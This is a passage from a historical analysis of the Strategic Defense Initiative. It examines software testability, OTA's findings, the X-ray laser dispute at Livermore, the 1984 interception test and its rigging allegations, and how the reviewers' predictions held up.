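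The reliability of the whole system depends on whether the battle groups fail independently. Suppose there are 100 battle groups, each with a 20 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, about 20 will fail, and there is practically no chance of losing 90. If they all run the same program and the same kind of attack triggers the same flaw, there is a 20 percent chance of losing all 100. Tests of a single battle group would give the same results in both cases.

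The Eastport Study Group suggested that different companies write software for different parts of the defense, so that one company's errors would be unlikely to appear everywhere. But it wanted research on whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes. Different programs could also share a wrong assumption about Soviet decoys, in which case having several companies would not help.

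Some coordination was still needed during the midcourse phase, when the computers would predict where warheads would land and try to prevent too many from reaching any one area. The group considered this valuable but conceded that it was difficult to test directly and that SDIO would have to rely on simulations.

### Where the two sides agreed

Parnas and his former colleagues agreed on most of the facts. Neither side thought anyone could run a full-scale test short of war, or that software of this size could be free of errors. The Eastport Study Group did not expect artificial intelligence, automatic programming or mathematical proof to be enough. It warned SDIO not to count on a breakthrough that would produce "10 million lines of error-free code", ten million lines being the Fletcher team's estimate of the software's length.

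The group also wrote that people can predict fairly accurately whether a software design is feasible only if they have built something quite similar. Parnas had said much the same about designing software. By this standard, the group's own conclusion that the software was feasible was an educated guess. The group recommended that SDIO find out more by funding several prototypes, each starting at about 25 person-years of work.

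Parnas and the Eastport group disagreed partly because they had different goals in mind. Parnas asked whether software could achieve what Reagan had called for in his 1983 speech. The Eastport group did not expect early deployments to be nearly perfect, and thought a later system would be good enough if no Soviet planner could be reasonably sure that an attack would succeed. A system that lost a few battle groups would fail to meet Reagan's goal, but might still meet the Eastport group's.

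The rest of the disagreement was about whether the software could keep working after some of its parts failed. Parnas had seen software do this, but only when the designers could predict the likely failures from past experience, the failures were rare and independent, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. A loosely coordinated defense might have spare capacity, and its parts might fail more independently than those of a centralized one. But its designers would still have no past experience of nuclear battle, its deadlines would be strict, and an enemy would be trying to make many parts fail together. The Eastport design therefore addressed some of Parnas's objections, but not the one about untested conditions.

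### OTA's judgment

In its appropriations law for fiscal year 1986, Congress asked OTA for a classified study of SDI's feasibility and ability to survive an attack, with an unclassified version for the public. The accompanying conference report required OTA to cover the software as well.

OTA appointed an 18-member advisory panel that included both Parnas and Charles Seitz. Richard Garwin, who had helped write the Union of Concerned Scientists' study, was also a member, as was Gerold Yonas, SDIO's former chief scientist. Other members came from the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories and from companies such as Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas. SDIO's chief scientist was an observer.

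The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) found "a significant probability (i.e., one large enough to take seriously)" that the defense would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. OTA defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 percent of expected performance, and acknowledged that the figure was arbitrary. Under this definition, a defense designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped 1,000 or fewer. Stopping only 5,000 would not count as a catastrophic failure, even though it would be disastrous for the cities below.

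OTA gave no number for the probability, and people on both sides supplied their own estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*, a short item based on a Washington Post story, said the defense "likely would" fail catastrophically. Gibbons, OTA's director, and Abrahamson, his counterpart at SDIO, then explained in a joint letter to the Post that a significant probability is not the same as a likelihood. Holmes (1988), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative: Myth and Reality*, a Heritage Foundation paper, quoted the letter and added that OTA really meant the chances of failure were remote, which OTA had not written either. A one-in-five chance, for example, would make failure unlikely but still worth taking seriously.

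OTA's finding was a judgment based on experience with other large systems. Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had told the Senate that comparable systems on the ground already had most of the qualities SDI needed, and that the public telephone network was the best example. OTA asked why people trust such systems and whether the same reasons would apply to SDI. It also examined Safeguard, an American missile defense system from the 1970s.

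| Reason for trust | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have used it for years, including under bad conditions | Yes | No | No |
| Engineers can predict the conditions it will meet | Yes | No | No |
| A failure costs its users little | Yes | No | No |
| Its tasks stay much the same over time | Yes | Yes | No |
| It grew out of systems that engineers understood well | Yes | Yes | No |
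| Its design is simple | Yes | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Its developers worked in a disciplined way | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Telephone engineers had about a century of experience with their network. They could measure the traffic, route calls around a broken switching center, and put the old equipment back if its replacement failed. A caller who lost a connection could dial again. But a group of Bell Laboratories engineers wrote to Congress that new equipment rarely worked reliably when first installed in the network, and that the controlling software then had about one error in every thousand lines. At that rate, 10 million lines would contain 10,000 errors. This number does not show how dangerous the software would be, since most errors may do little harm and a single one may be fatal. Parnas called error statistics "excellent diversions" for this reason.

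Safeguard was a closer match, but its task was easier because it was designed to defend a small area late in a missile's flight. Its designers could build on earlier systems going back to the anti-aircraft guns of the Second World War, while nobody had comparable experience with the boost phase. Engineers tested Safeguard by firing one or two missiles at a time toward a Pacific test range.

SDIO replied that its software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. It added that the military had deployed other systems without complete tests, such as the Minuteman nuclear missile and AEGIS, the Navy's computerized system for defending ships. AEGIS was a serious precedent because its combat software had about 2 million instructions and the Navy had put it into service after using it only in simulations and tests. OTA also granted that both superpowers relied for deterrence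 on nuclear forces they had never tested in war.

This shows that demanding a complete test before any deployment would be unreasonable. But Minuteman fits the Eastport group's reasoning about independent missiles, since engineers can learn a good deal about the others by flight-testing one. With AEGIS, the Navy could learn from a failure on one ship and correct the software on the rest, but a nationwide missile defense might have only one battle. Minuteman is therefore a good precedent only if SDIO could build the defense from parts that fail independently.

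Supporters of SDI thought the software could be trusted. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) objected that critics such as OTA had assumed a single, centralized program. It argued for a loosely coordinated design such as Brilliant Pebbles, a proposal for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own computer. The paper also repeated the Eastport group's estimate that loose coordination would require 20 percent more weapons, although OTA had pointed out that the analysis behind this estimate was not available.

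OTA had considered designs with less coordination and thought they might make the software more dependable, though nobody could measure by how much. Computers that share less information have to track more objects themselves, and each may have to tell warheads from decoys. Communications would not become much simpler either, because exchanging a little tracking data reliably is nearly as hard as exchanging a lot. OTA did agree that SDIO's proposed first phase would need simpler software than later phases, because its orbiting interceptors would be too far apart to get in each other's way very often.

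Frederick Brooks, a leading software engineer, told the Senate that he saw no reason why engineers could not build SDI's software with existing technology. But he was known for advising developers to "plan to throw one away", because the first version of a large new system is usually barely usable. Both the Eastport group and OTA quoted this advice. The advice works only if developers find out what is wrong with the first version before anyone depends on it.

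The United States might still want a defense whose software it could not fully trust, because the Soviet Union could not be sure that the defense would fail, and that doubt might be enough to discourage an attack. OTA thought the risk might be acceptable for a first phase with only a small effect on the strategic balance. It did not think the United States would want to base a major change in nuclear strategy on a system in which it had little confidence.

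### How many tests would be enough

Suppose SDIO could somehow stage realistic trials of the whole defense. If the defense has a probability p of failing catastrophically in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the testers need enough trials without a failure that

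(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small values of p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The 95 percent means that if the true failure rate were p or higher, an unbroken run of successes this long would occur at most one time in twenty.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all successful | Estimate from 3/p | Time at one trial a week |
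|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 30 | About 7 months |
| 5 percent | 59 | 60 | About 14 months |
| 1 percent | 299 | 300 | Almost 6 years |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 3,000 | About 58 years |

If one trial failed, the testers would need about 470 trials in total, instead of 299, to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent. In practice, engineers would correct the error that caused the failure, which would produce a different program. OTA noted that earlier failure data do not apply to a component after someone has modified it, and that corrections often introduce new errors. Strictly speaking, the testers would have to start counting again from zero. They would also have to start again whenever the United States changed the software to deal with a new Soviet missile or decoy, so the Soviet Union would partly control how long the testing took.

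The rule does not require testers to try every possible case, which would be hopeless even for simple programs. John Shore, a member of OTA's panel, calculated that checking every addition an eight-digit calculator can perform would take about 1.3 billion years at one trial per second. A few hundred well-chosen trials can support a useful conclusion, but only about the kinds of situations the testers drew them from.

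According to OTA, testers have to know the full range of the software's inputs and internal states, choose among them at random, and recognize a catastrophic result. For missile defense, they would also have to understand the Soviet threat and its countermeasures, and closely reproduce the conditions of a nuclear battle.

Many tests that look like separate trials would not meet these requirements. A program that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs will normally do the same thing, so running one simulated battle 300 times provides only one trial. If the testers vary the number of missiles but always use the same decoys, they learn only about attacks with those decoys. If the Soviet Union then used a different decoy, the 300 successes would put no upper limit on the probability that the software would fail.

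An enemy also doesn't choose attacks at random. Suppose the defense fails against 1 percent of all possible attacks. In random trials it would succeed about 99 times out of 100, but against an enemy who has found one of its weaknesses it could fail every time. The same problem applies to AI systems today.

SDIO's confidence in simulation therefore mattered a great deal. Engineers usually check a simulator by comparing its predictions with what happens, but OTA could not see how anyone would get real data on mass missile launches, the effects of many nuclear explosions on sensors, or an enemy's choice of countermeasures. The Eastport Study Group had recommended building several separate simulators and comparing their results, as well as using "red teams" to invent attacks. These are good ways to find mistakes in a simulator or attacks that its designers overlooked. But if all the simulators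 share a wrong assumption about Soviet decoys, comparing their results won't reveal it.

The Heritage Foundation argued that simulated attacks would be realistic tests because a computer cannot distinguish them from real ones. It cannot, but a simulated attack contains only what its designers put into it. By OTA's count in mid-1987, SDIO was spending about $78 million of its $276 million for battle management on simulations and simulation technology, and only $2.5 million on new methods of software engineering.

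### The three missing chapters

OTA delivered the classified study to Congress at the end of August 1987. The public version came out about eight months later without the last three chapters, which dealt with countermeasures and attacks on the defense itself.

In the preface, OTA complained that the Pentagon's bureaucracy had moved "very slowly" and sometimes not at all. From late November, SDIO staff helped OTA revise the entire report until both agreed that nothing in it was secret. The Defense Department agreed to release the first nine chapters but not the others. As with the APS study, SDIO was more willing to publish a review of its own programme than other parts of the government were.

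OTA explained in the preface what was missing and why, printed the missing chapters' tables of contents, and gave their main conclusions in the summary. It insisted that the chapters contained nothing an adversary did not already know, and wrote that withholding them "stifles rational public debate". Readers could see what OTA had concluded about survivability but could not check how it had reached those conclusions.

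The main threat was a nuclear-armed rocket that the Soviet Union could fire from the ground at satellites. Its explosion could destroy satellites over such a large area that the rocket might not need to home in on its target. The Soviet Union had deployed fast nuclear interceptors around Moscow more than 15 years earlier, and OTA saw no technical reason why it could not have anti-satellite versions with decoys by the mid-1990s. These could probably degrade the first phase of the defense severely. SDIO answered that combining measures such as maneuvering, shielding and shooting back could protect the satellites. OTA thought the outcome would depend on the details of both sides' systems, and did not find categorical predictions credible either way.

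The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had repeatedly asked the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) and its contractors for studies of space mines, which are satellites that follow another satellite and explode on command. OTA concluded that nobody had done an adequate analysis. SDIO and its contractors also had not seriously studied what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union both had comparable defenses in orbit. OTA warned that each country could then have a strong incentive to attack the other's defenses first.

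## The X-ray laser and the 1984 interception test

Outsiders had much less information about two earlier claims than about OTA's study, whose readers at least knew which chapters were missing. The first claim was that Livermore's X-ray laser was on its way to becoming a weapon, and the second was that an Army interceptor had found and struck a dummy warhead in space. Most of the evidence for both was secret. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, reported on the laser in 1986 and 1988 and on the interceptor in 1994.

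### A laser powered by a bomb

Livermore called its design Excalibur. A nuclear bomb in space would sit inside a bundle of thin rods, each aimed at a different missile. When the bomb exploded, its X-rays would turn the rods into hot, charged gas and leave many of the atoms with extra energy. An atom that releases this energy as an X-ray can trigger others to do the same, so a ray grows stronger as it travels along a rod. Each rod would send out a beam just before the explosion destroyed the weapon.

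Ordinary mirrors cannot focus such X-rays, so the beam's width depends on the shape of the rod. A rod of length L and width w lets the rays spread over an angle of roughly w / L. A thinner rod gives a narrower beam, but only up to a point, because diffraction spreads X-rays of wavelength λ by about λ / w. The best compromise is where the two are equal:

w = √(λL)

The actual rod length and wavelength were secret. Assuming a 2-meter rod and a wavelength of one billionth of a meter, the rod width that minimizes beam spread is about 0.045 millimeters, and the beam still spreads by about 22 millionths of a radian. At 2,000 kilometers, the beam would be about 45 meters across, so most of its energy would miss the booster.

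Brightness is inversely proportional to the square of the beam's angle, so a beam ten times narrower is 100 times as bright. In the first half of 1984, Livermore scientists developed a second idea on paper, Super-Excalibur, which was meant to be much brighter than the original.

### What Teller and Wood told officials

The main public record of the dispute is GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988). GAO wrote it for Representative George Brown and replaced secret dates and numbers with vague phrases, such as "in the foreseeable future".

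Edward Teller, who had helped found Livermore, wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, on 22 December 1983 that the laboratory had demonstrated an X-ray laser. He added that theory and experiment were in "essentially quantitative agreement" on three of the quantities measured in a nuclear test, and that the programme was ready for engineering. He later explained that, to a theoretical physicist like him, the basic scientific question was whether such a laser could exist, and that once a test had shown that it could, only engineering remained.

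On 28 December 1984 Teller wrote to Paul Nitze and to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, mainly about Super-Excalibur. Livermore had begun experiments on possible components but had not tried the concept in a nuclear test. Teller told McFarlane that with moderate support and "considerable luck" it might be accomplished "in principle" within a few years. To Nitze he wrote that one module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down every land-based Soviet missile in its field of view. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 such missiles. If each beam destroyed one missile, the module would need about 1,400 separately aimed beams to destroy them all, compared with up to fifty for the original Excalibur.

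Lowell Wood, Teller's colleague at Livermore, briefed CIA Director William Casey on 23 April 1985. He showed artists' drawings of the laser in use and said how many beams it could aim independently, a figure GAO left out because it was secret. He also listed five conditions that he said nuclear tests had already met.

### Woodruff's unsent letters

Roy Woodruff was the associate director responsible for the X-ray laser programme. He thought Teller was describing "a paper weapon" as if it were almost real, and he twice drafted a correction.

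The first letter, to Keyworth, was dated six days after Teller's. Woodruff wanted to replace "essentially quantitative agreement" with "solid qualitative agreement", and to say that many physics questions remained and that the laser was not ready for engineering. In the second, to Nitze, he wrote that with current funding Livermore could not reach even Excalibur's brightness by the end of the twentieth century. With about $150 million a year for several years, it could do so in the foreseeable future, but a complete weapon would take more years and several billion dollars. He wrote that ever building something close to Teller's desk-sized module was "not impossible, but very unlikely."

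Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send either letter, and Woodruff sent neither. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a physicist who had received briefings on the laser and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". Batzel thought the 1984 letters contained plenty of qualifiers and claimed nothing that violated the laws of physics. He did not object to Woodruff's technical comments to Nitze, but he didn't want him asking an arms control adviser for money, because Livermore's budget came through the Energy Department.

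Batzel did not stop Woodruff from speaking to officials. Woodruff saw Keyworth briefly in February 1984, and a year later he spent about two hours with Nitze and went through Teller's letter in detail, but left him nothing in writing. He assumed Batzel would object again if he wrote to McFarlane, so he didn't. He also couldn't get a meeting with Casey. McFarlane and Casey, two of the four senior recipients, therefore never heard his side from him.

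Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985. In April 1987 he filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran Livermore, alleging that Batzel had retaliated against him. GAO did not examine the grievance.

### Measuring the beam

In November 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported that the instruments used in the nuclear tests had a design flaw. It also reported that scientists at Livermore, at Los Alamos and in JASON, a group that advises the government on defense science, had found serious technical problems. Two members of Congress asked GAO to investigate.

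GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) reports the Energy Department's explanation that it measured the laser's total power, color, beam spread, and when it turned on and off. The pulse was so intense that it affected the measuring device during the recording. Everyone GAO interviewed agreed that the laser had worked, but they could not be sure how powerful it had been.

GAO agreed with the department that this was not a "design flaw", though it could not explain why in an unclassified report. But it confirmed that past calculations of the absolute power had been inaccurate. Livermore presented results to SDIO in June 1985 and had to return in July with revised figures. GAO saw no need for the laboratory to have delayed its latest nuclear test.

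The scientists whom the newspaper had described as critics were participants in the programme or peer reviewers, and they generally supported it. They had helped identify a real problem, and SDIO learned of the revised figures within about a month. But Wood had briefed Casey in April using the uncorrected results. Two of his five conditions, on the laser's energy and efficiency, were among the statements Woodruff disputed.

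### What the auditors compared

The Energy Department also asked two physicists to investigate Woodruff's allegations. George Dacey had been president of Sandia, another weapons laboratory, and John Foster was a former director of Livermore. They found in 1987 that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had presented their views as their own, not the laboratory's. Foster reported that the officials who had received the claims, including Nitze and McFarlane, did not feel misled. Dacey thought that Batzel had acted within his authority but that the record would have been more complete with more of Woodruff's views in writing.

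GAO was more independent of the laboratories, but it did not try to decide who was right about the laser. It compared what Teller and Wood had told officials with what Livermore's managers, including Woodruff, had told the same officials, and it used the managers' statements as the standard without checking them. The table shows the results for the main disputed claims.

| Claim | Woodruff's objection | What GAO found |
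|---|---|---|
| Three factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions (Teller, 1983) | The agreement was only qualitative | Weeks later Woodruff himself wrote that two of the three were in "excellent quantitative agreement" |
| The laser was ready for engineering (Teller, 1983) | Important physics experiments came first | Woodruff's successor, George Miller, said it was not ready then or in 1988 |
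| Livermore would reach Excalibur's brightness in the foreseeable future (Teller, 1984) | Only with much more money | Managers had given similar dates since 1982, assuming budgets that never came |
| One module could destroy all land-based Soviet missiles (Teller, 1984) | Very unlikely | GAO did not look for similar statements in the official records |
| The laser could have a certain number of independently aimable beams (Wood, 1985) | Wood was "selling Super-Excalibur" | Miller had used similar wording earlier that month |

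GAO concluded that Livermore's managers had made statements similar to most of those Woodruff objected to, which is a serious point against him. His January 1984 memorandum went at least as far as Teller's letter on two of the three measurements, and nobody at Livermore had a fixed rule for when agreement became "quantitative". Soon after Teller's letters of December 1984, Woodruff also began including the Super-Excalibur goal in his own presentations. In February 1985 he wrote in an internal draft that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept", but that draft did not go to the Energy Department.

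However, similar statements from the same laboratory may all be too optimistic. Woodruff's memorandum also said that Livermore needed more data before it could judge whether a weapon was feasible, a stage well short of engineering. GAO's comparison also omitted the claim about destroying the whole Soviet force, which mattered most for deciding what SDI could achieve. Batzel had told a House committee in February 1986 that there were "no data at this stage of the game" to support that claim, and he told GAO that no data refuted it either.

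GAO also asked selected Livermore scientists whether the disputed statements were accurate, and found no general agreement. Most of those with an opinion thought Super-Excalibur was conceivable or "not impossible" within a few years. That is a low standard for advice to the national security adviser. Woodruff had used the same words about the desk-sized weapon while calling it very unlikely.

Representative Pete Stark, a California Democrat, called the investigation "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and demanded a retraction. GAO refused. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), it stood by its conclusion that Teller's letters were "not unwarranted at the time". It conceded that some scientists might have since changed their minds, but said it had verified that it "accurately reported what we were told". That is a good defense of the interviews, but it doesn't answer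 the objection that GAO had used Livermore's own statements as its standard, or show that Teller's forecasts were sound.

### A hit over the Pacific

The second claim concerned a single test on 10 June 1984, when the Army's Homing Overlay Experiment destroyed a dummy warhead by hitting it. The Army had been planning the experiment since the 1970s, so work on the technology was well under way before Reagan's speech.

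Army historians describe the test in The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007). A missile carried the target from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California toward Kwajalein Atoll, about 4,500 miles away. Radar at Kwajalein detected the target, and the Army launched the interceptor about 20 minutes into the target's flight. Above the atmosphere, the interceptor's infrared sensor searched for the target's heat. Its computer selected one object in view as the real target and steered the interceptor toward it. Just before impact, the interceptor opened a ring of metal spokes 13 feet across to improve the chance of a hit.

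The two objects met at more than 4 miles per second, or about 6.4 kilometers per second. At that speed each kilogram carries

½ × 6,400² ≈ 20 million joules

which is about five times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. The interceptor therefore didn't need an explosive, and earlier American interceptors had relied on nuclear warheads because they could not get close enough.

NZPA-AP's *Success in U.S. missile tests* reports that the Pentagon announced the hit and acknowledged that the three previous attempts had failed. The Army historians call those flights "not completely successful" and say they supplied 90 percent of the data the Army needed. Even if the earlier misses are not counted against the design, one success rules out only hit rates below 5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level used for the software trials. The hit was strong evidence that a collision in space was possible,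 but it gave very little information about how often the interceptor would succeed.

### The charge that the test was rigged

In August 1993 the New York Times reported that officials had rigged the 1984 test. The Los Angeles Times article *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* summarized the story, which relied on four unnamed former Reagan officials. They said that a deception programme meant to mislead the Soviet Union had also misled Congress and helped persuade it to spend more on SDI. An unnamed scientist said that Congress didn't ask questions because the hit "looked beautiful."

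Allegedly, the target carried a radio beacon and the interceptor carried a receiver that homed in on it. Some critics of SDI accepted the story at once. Tirman (1993), in *A Big Hoax to Match a Big Lie*, wrote that "the hoaxes worked".

In September, The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* set out former officials' technical response. They said the beacon was there for range safety, its signal was too weak and of the wrong type for guidance, and the interceptor had no receiver for it. Daniel Graham, the High Frontier campaigner, added that a radio-guided interceptor would have needed a different guidance system and the cooperation of many Lockheed engineers. Weinberger denied that anyone had deceived Congress and said there was no reason to deceive Moscow, because "they knew what we were doing". Serving Army officials also denied the charge, but told Aviation Week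 (1993) that some of their actions could have been misinterpreted.

A Senate subcommittee chairman asked GAO to investigate. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) cleared the Army of the main accusation. Test data were consistent with a collision, and the collision, not an explosive charge, destroyed the target. Records also supported the Army's account that the interceptor had followed its infrared sensor rather than a beacon.

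But the Pentagon did have a deception plan, which was to make near misses look like hits so that the Soviet Union would overestimate American missile defenses. The plan was in place for the first two flights but did not affect their outcomes, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. Some of the equipment stayed on the target but did not interfere with the interceptor. Nobody told Congress about the plan. The anonymous officials were therefore right that a deception program had existed, and although Weinberger said there had been no reason to deceive Moscow, his own department had thought there was.

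GAO also found that the Pentagon had made the target more visible in infrared because it was unsure how well the sensor would work. The Pentagon had not told Congress about this change either. GAO considered the change reasonable and concluded that the Army and the Pentagon had not misrepresented the test.

Engineers had good reason to brighten the target if they wanted to learn whether the interceptor could steer itself into it, because the interceptor had to see it first. But a midcourse defense has to find cold warheads that the enemy may have made even harder to see. The signal reaching a sensor falls with the square of the distance, so a target four times as bright is visible from twice as far away. If the sensor could see the target at 100 miles instead of 50, the interceptor would have about 25 seconds to correct its course instead of 12. Congress needed to know that the target had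 been made brighter to judge how relevant the hit was to a real attack.

The Army historians complain that newspapers gave the accusation much more attention than GAO's findings. Their own account of the investigation covers the beacon but leaves out the deception plan and the brighter target.

### Livermore on its rivals' interceptors

By 1987 the Pentagon wanted to deploy kinetic interceptors first, and scientists at Livermore were among those who questioned the plan. Christopher Cunningham, who led the laboratory's strategic defense group, calculated that stopping the Soviet missiles of the 1990s would take 30,000 to 40,000 orbiting interceptors. The Boston Globe reported his figures on 13 August, in an article now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative I (6 of 8)*. According to the article, the administration was planning on 7,000 to 10,000, far more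 than the 2,100 in the plan that White House officials had reviewed in January.

Cunningham's main reason was that the new Soviet SS-24 and SS-25 missiles burned for about three minutes instead of five. An interceptor flying at 5 kilometers per second covers 1,500 kilometers in five minutes but only 900 in three. The area it can defend shrinks by a factor of (1,500 / 900)², or about 2.8, so a defense that needed 10,000 interceptors would now need 28,000. The SS-24 could also divide its ten warheads between two buses, which would give the defender more targets.

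John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists, a critic of SDI, welcomed the study but pointed out that Livermore had "an institutional interest" in criticizing interceptors. Livermore worked on lasers, while Rockwell was developing the interceptors. The Wall Street Journal, which supported SDI, also described the study as a warning against a competing technology. It complained that the San Francisco Chronicle had reported that 100,000 interceptors would be needed against existing Soviet missiles, when Cunningham had found that 10,000 would be enough.

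Despite the conflict of interest, there were good reasons to take the numbers seriously. Cunningham based his article on a classified study that SDIO had commissioned. The computer model came from the George C. Marshall Institute, which supported SDI, and Cunningham published his results in Livermore's public magazine. He said that SDIO officials accepted his technical assumptions and disputed only how soon the Soviet Union could change its missiles. The Soviet Union had already begun to deploy the SS-24 and SS-25, and Weinberger hoped to start deploying the defense in 1994 or 1995.

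The Marshall Institute drew a different conclusion from the same calculations. It said that a three-layer defense would still stop 60 percent of a modernized Soviet force, and that this would practically remove the risk of a first strike. As with Hoffman's leaky defense, the two sides could disagree about whether the defense was good enough even when they accepted the same numbers.

### Dissenters, rivals and auditors

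Woodruff could respond to Teller within days because he already knew the secret evidence, whereas an outside panel would have needed months to get clearances and briefings. But Woodruff worked for Batzel, and he did not send his letters after Batzel objected. Livermore later agreed to write a formal policy distinguishing the laboratory's official views from those of individual scientists. This would help officials know whose opinion they were reading, but it would not ensure that they also received the opposing one.

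A laboratory has the expertise and motive to find weaknesses in a rival's work, but less reason to publicize weaknesses in its own. Livermore printed its doubts about interceptors in its magazine, while Woodruff's doubts about the X-ray laser stayed in his files. Competition between laboratories therefore provides useful criticism only when a technology has a competitor with access to the evidence.

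Auditors can demand records from all of them. This worked well for the interception test, because the main questions were about what had happened and the Army had kept the data. But GAO reported a year after the Clinton administration had declared SDI over, when Congress had already spent some $30 billion. The X-ray laser dispute was about what engineers might one day build, and Livermore's files could not settle that. The question needed physicists with clearances and no stake in the answer. The few APS panel members who had examined the laser in secret, and found its use as a weapon unproven, came closer to filling that role.

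## How the assessments held up, from 1987 to Golden Dome

The United States never deployed any part of the defense that the reviewers had examined, including its beam weapons. By 1993 the Clinton administration had renamed SDIO, cut its planned budgets for the rest of the decade by about half, and given priority to ground-based systems, especially those that protect troops abroad. Reviewers who doubted SDI were mostly right about what the country would have by 2000, but some of their predictions were never really tested.

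### What became of the beam weapons

Much of the public accounting of SDI's spending comes from Abrahamson and Cooper, former SDIO directors with an interest in defending the programme. They did so in a 1993 paper, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive*. They put directed energy at 20 to 25 percent of spending, or roughly $6 billion to $7.5 billion out of $30 billion, kinetic interceptors at about a quarter, and sensors at slightly more than a quarter. They say the X-ray laser took less than 0.2 percent, but this covers only SDIO's own money, not the Energy Department's.

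Spending on directed energy fell sharply after President George H. W. Bush redirected SDI in January 1991. By 1993, Congress had funded beam weapons below their pre-SDIO level for three years. Abrahamson and Cooper insist that the cuts did not result from "any technical failure", and they cite a GAO finding that the programmes had met many of their original objectives.

The space-based laser remained a candidate for missile defense the longest. The Congressional Budget Office (2002) was still estimating the cost of a constellation of these lasers in January 2002. Other beam research shifted to new uses. By 1993 the Air Force was looking at lasers carried on aircraft, and the Energy Department was studying whether particle beams could make nuclear waste shorter-lived. Livermore needed nuclear explosions to develop the X-ray laser, and the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992.

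### How the predictions fared

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Carter, 1984: a near-perfect defense is too remote a prospect to guide policy | Right so far |
| Union of Concerned Scientists, 1984: a defense would need 2,400 laser satellites | Wrong, and the group corrected it |
| Weinberger, 1987: deployment could start in 1994 or 1995 | Wrong |
| APS, 1987: no substantial deployment of beam weapons before 2000 | Right |
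| APS, 1987: an informed decision on beam weapons needs a decade or more of research | Untested, because Congress cut the research |
| OTA, 1988: Soviet anti-satellite weapons could severely degrade the first phase | Untested |
| OTA, 1988: a significant probability that the software fails catastrophically in its first battle | Untested |

The APS panel deserves only partial credit for its forecast about 2000, because a prediction that a weapon will not exist by a certain date comes true if Congress stops paying for it. Later events suggest that the panel's ten-year estimate was, if anything, too short. In September 2026 the general in charge of the current American missile-defense programme put directed energy in a stage due for completion in 2035. But nobody knows how far the research would have got with steady funding.

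Some of the critics' political forecasts held up less well than their technical judgments. Abrahamson and Cooper quote four former officials, including Robert McNamara, who wrote in the winter of 1984–85 that it was "wholly impossible" to have both good arms control agreements and the Star Wars programme as it stood. The superpowers later agreed to deep cuts in nuclear weapons while SDI research continued. Abrahamson and Cooper go much further and credit SDI with hastening the end of the Cold War. They cite several Soviet and Russian officials who said something similar, but such recollections cannot show how much SDI mattered compared with the Soviet Union's other troubles.

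The directors' technical case did not depend on beam weapons. They credited SDI with making sensors and guidance equipment much smaller and cheaper. The price of one infrared camera had fallen from $1 million to $35,000. The interceptor that hit its target in 1984 weighed more than a ton, and they thought engineers could now build better ones weighing a few tens of pounds. They also counted 97 commercial products.

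They argued that most of the $30 billion would have gone to the same technologies without SDI. The Pentagon had already planned to spend about $15 billion from 1984 to 1988, and Congress appropriated only slightly more. This makes SDI look cheap, but it also means that much of the technology would probably have appeared anyway. Their remaining argument for SDI is that central management produced results years sooner. In their best example, a 1986 experiment in which one spacecraft intercepted another went from concept to launch in 13 months. That is impressively fast, but it doesn't show how quickly the rest of the research would have gone under the armed services.

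### What the reviews changed

Between 1985 and 1993, Congress appropriated almost 30 percent less for SDI than the White House requested. The cuts began more than two years before the APS study appeared. Carter's paper and the other early critiques may have made the cuts easier to defend, but no one can tell how large the budgets would have been without those critiques.

The APS study also came out too late to explain the decision to deploy kinetic interceptors first. In late 1986, SDIO's planners settled on a phased deployment that left beam weapons for later phases. SDIO had the panel's draft by then, but it also had a simpler reason for this order, which was that interceptors were closer to being ready.

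The end of the Cold War had a clearer effect. Bush ordered an independent review of SDI, which recommended in March 1990 that the programme concentrate on defending against limited attacks and shorter-range missiles. He adopted the recommendation in January 1991, and SDI's goal changed from weakening an attack by thousands of warheads to stopping at most 100 to 200, about as many as a single submarine commander might launch without authority. Iraq's missile attacks during the Gulf War then helped persuade Congress to increase the total budget.

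Funding for directed energy kept falling even while that total grew, so a general fall in defense spending cannot fully explain the cuts. Abrahamson and Cooper blamed a widespread belief that beam weapons were a distant prospect, which they attributed to "Star Wars" imagery. The APS panel had given the public much better reasons for that belief. But the threat had also become smaller and more immediate, which favored the weapons that would be ready soonest. Both explanations predict the same cuts, so the budget figures cannot distinguish between them.

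The end of the Cold War was probably more important in the decision not to deploy a national defense. According to Abrahamson and Cooper, Congress declined to fund an early first site because it saw no imminent threat to American territory. Both men had an obvious interest in blaming something other than the technology, but their explanation fits the timing and Congress's continued support for defenses for troops abroad.

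The technical arguments may have had more influence on what supporters had to prove. In its fiscal year 1986 defense authorization law, Congress made the Nitze criteria a condition for deployment. Supporters later promoted Brilliant Pebbles as the first space-based design with a real prospect of meeting the criteria.

### The physicists return, in 2003 and 2025

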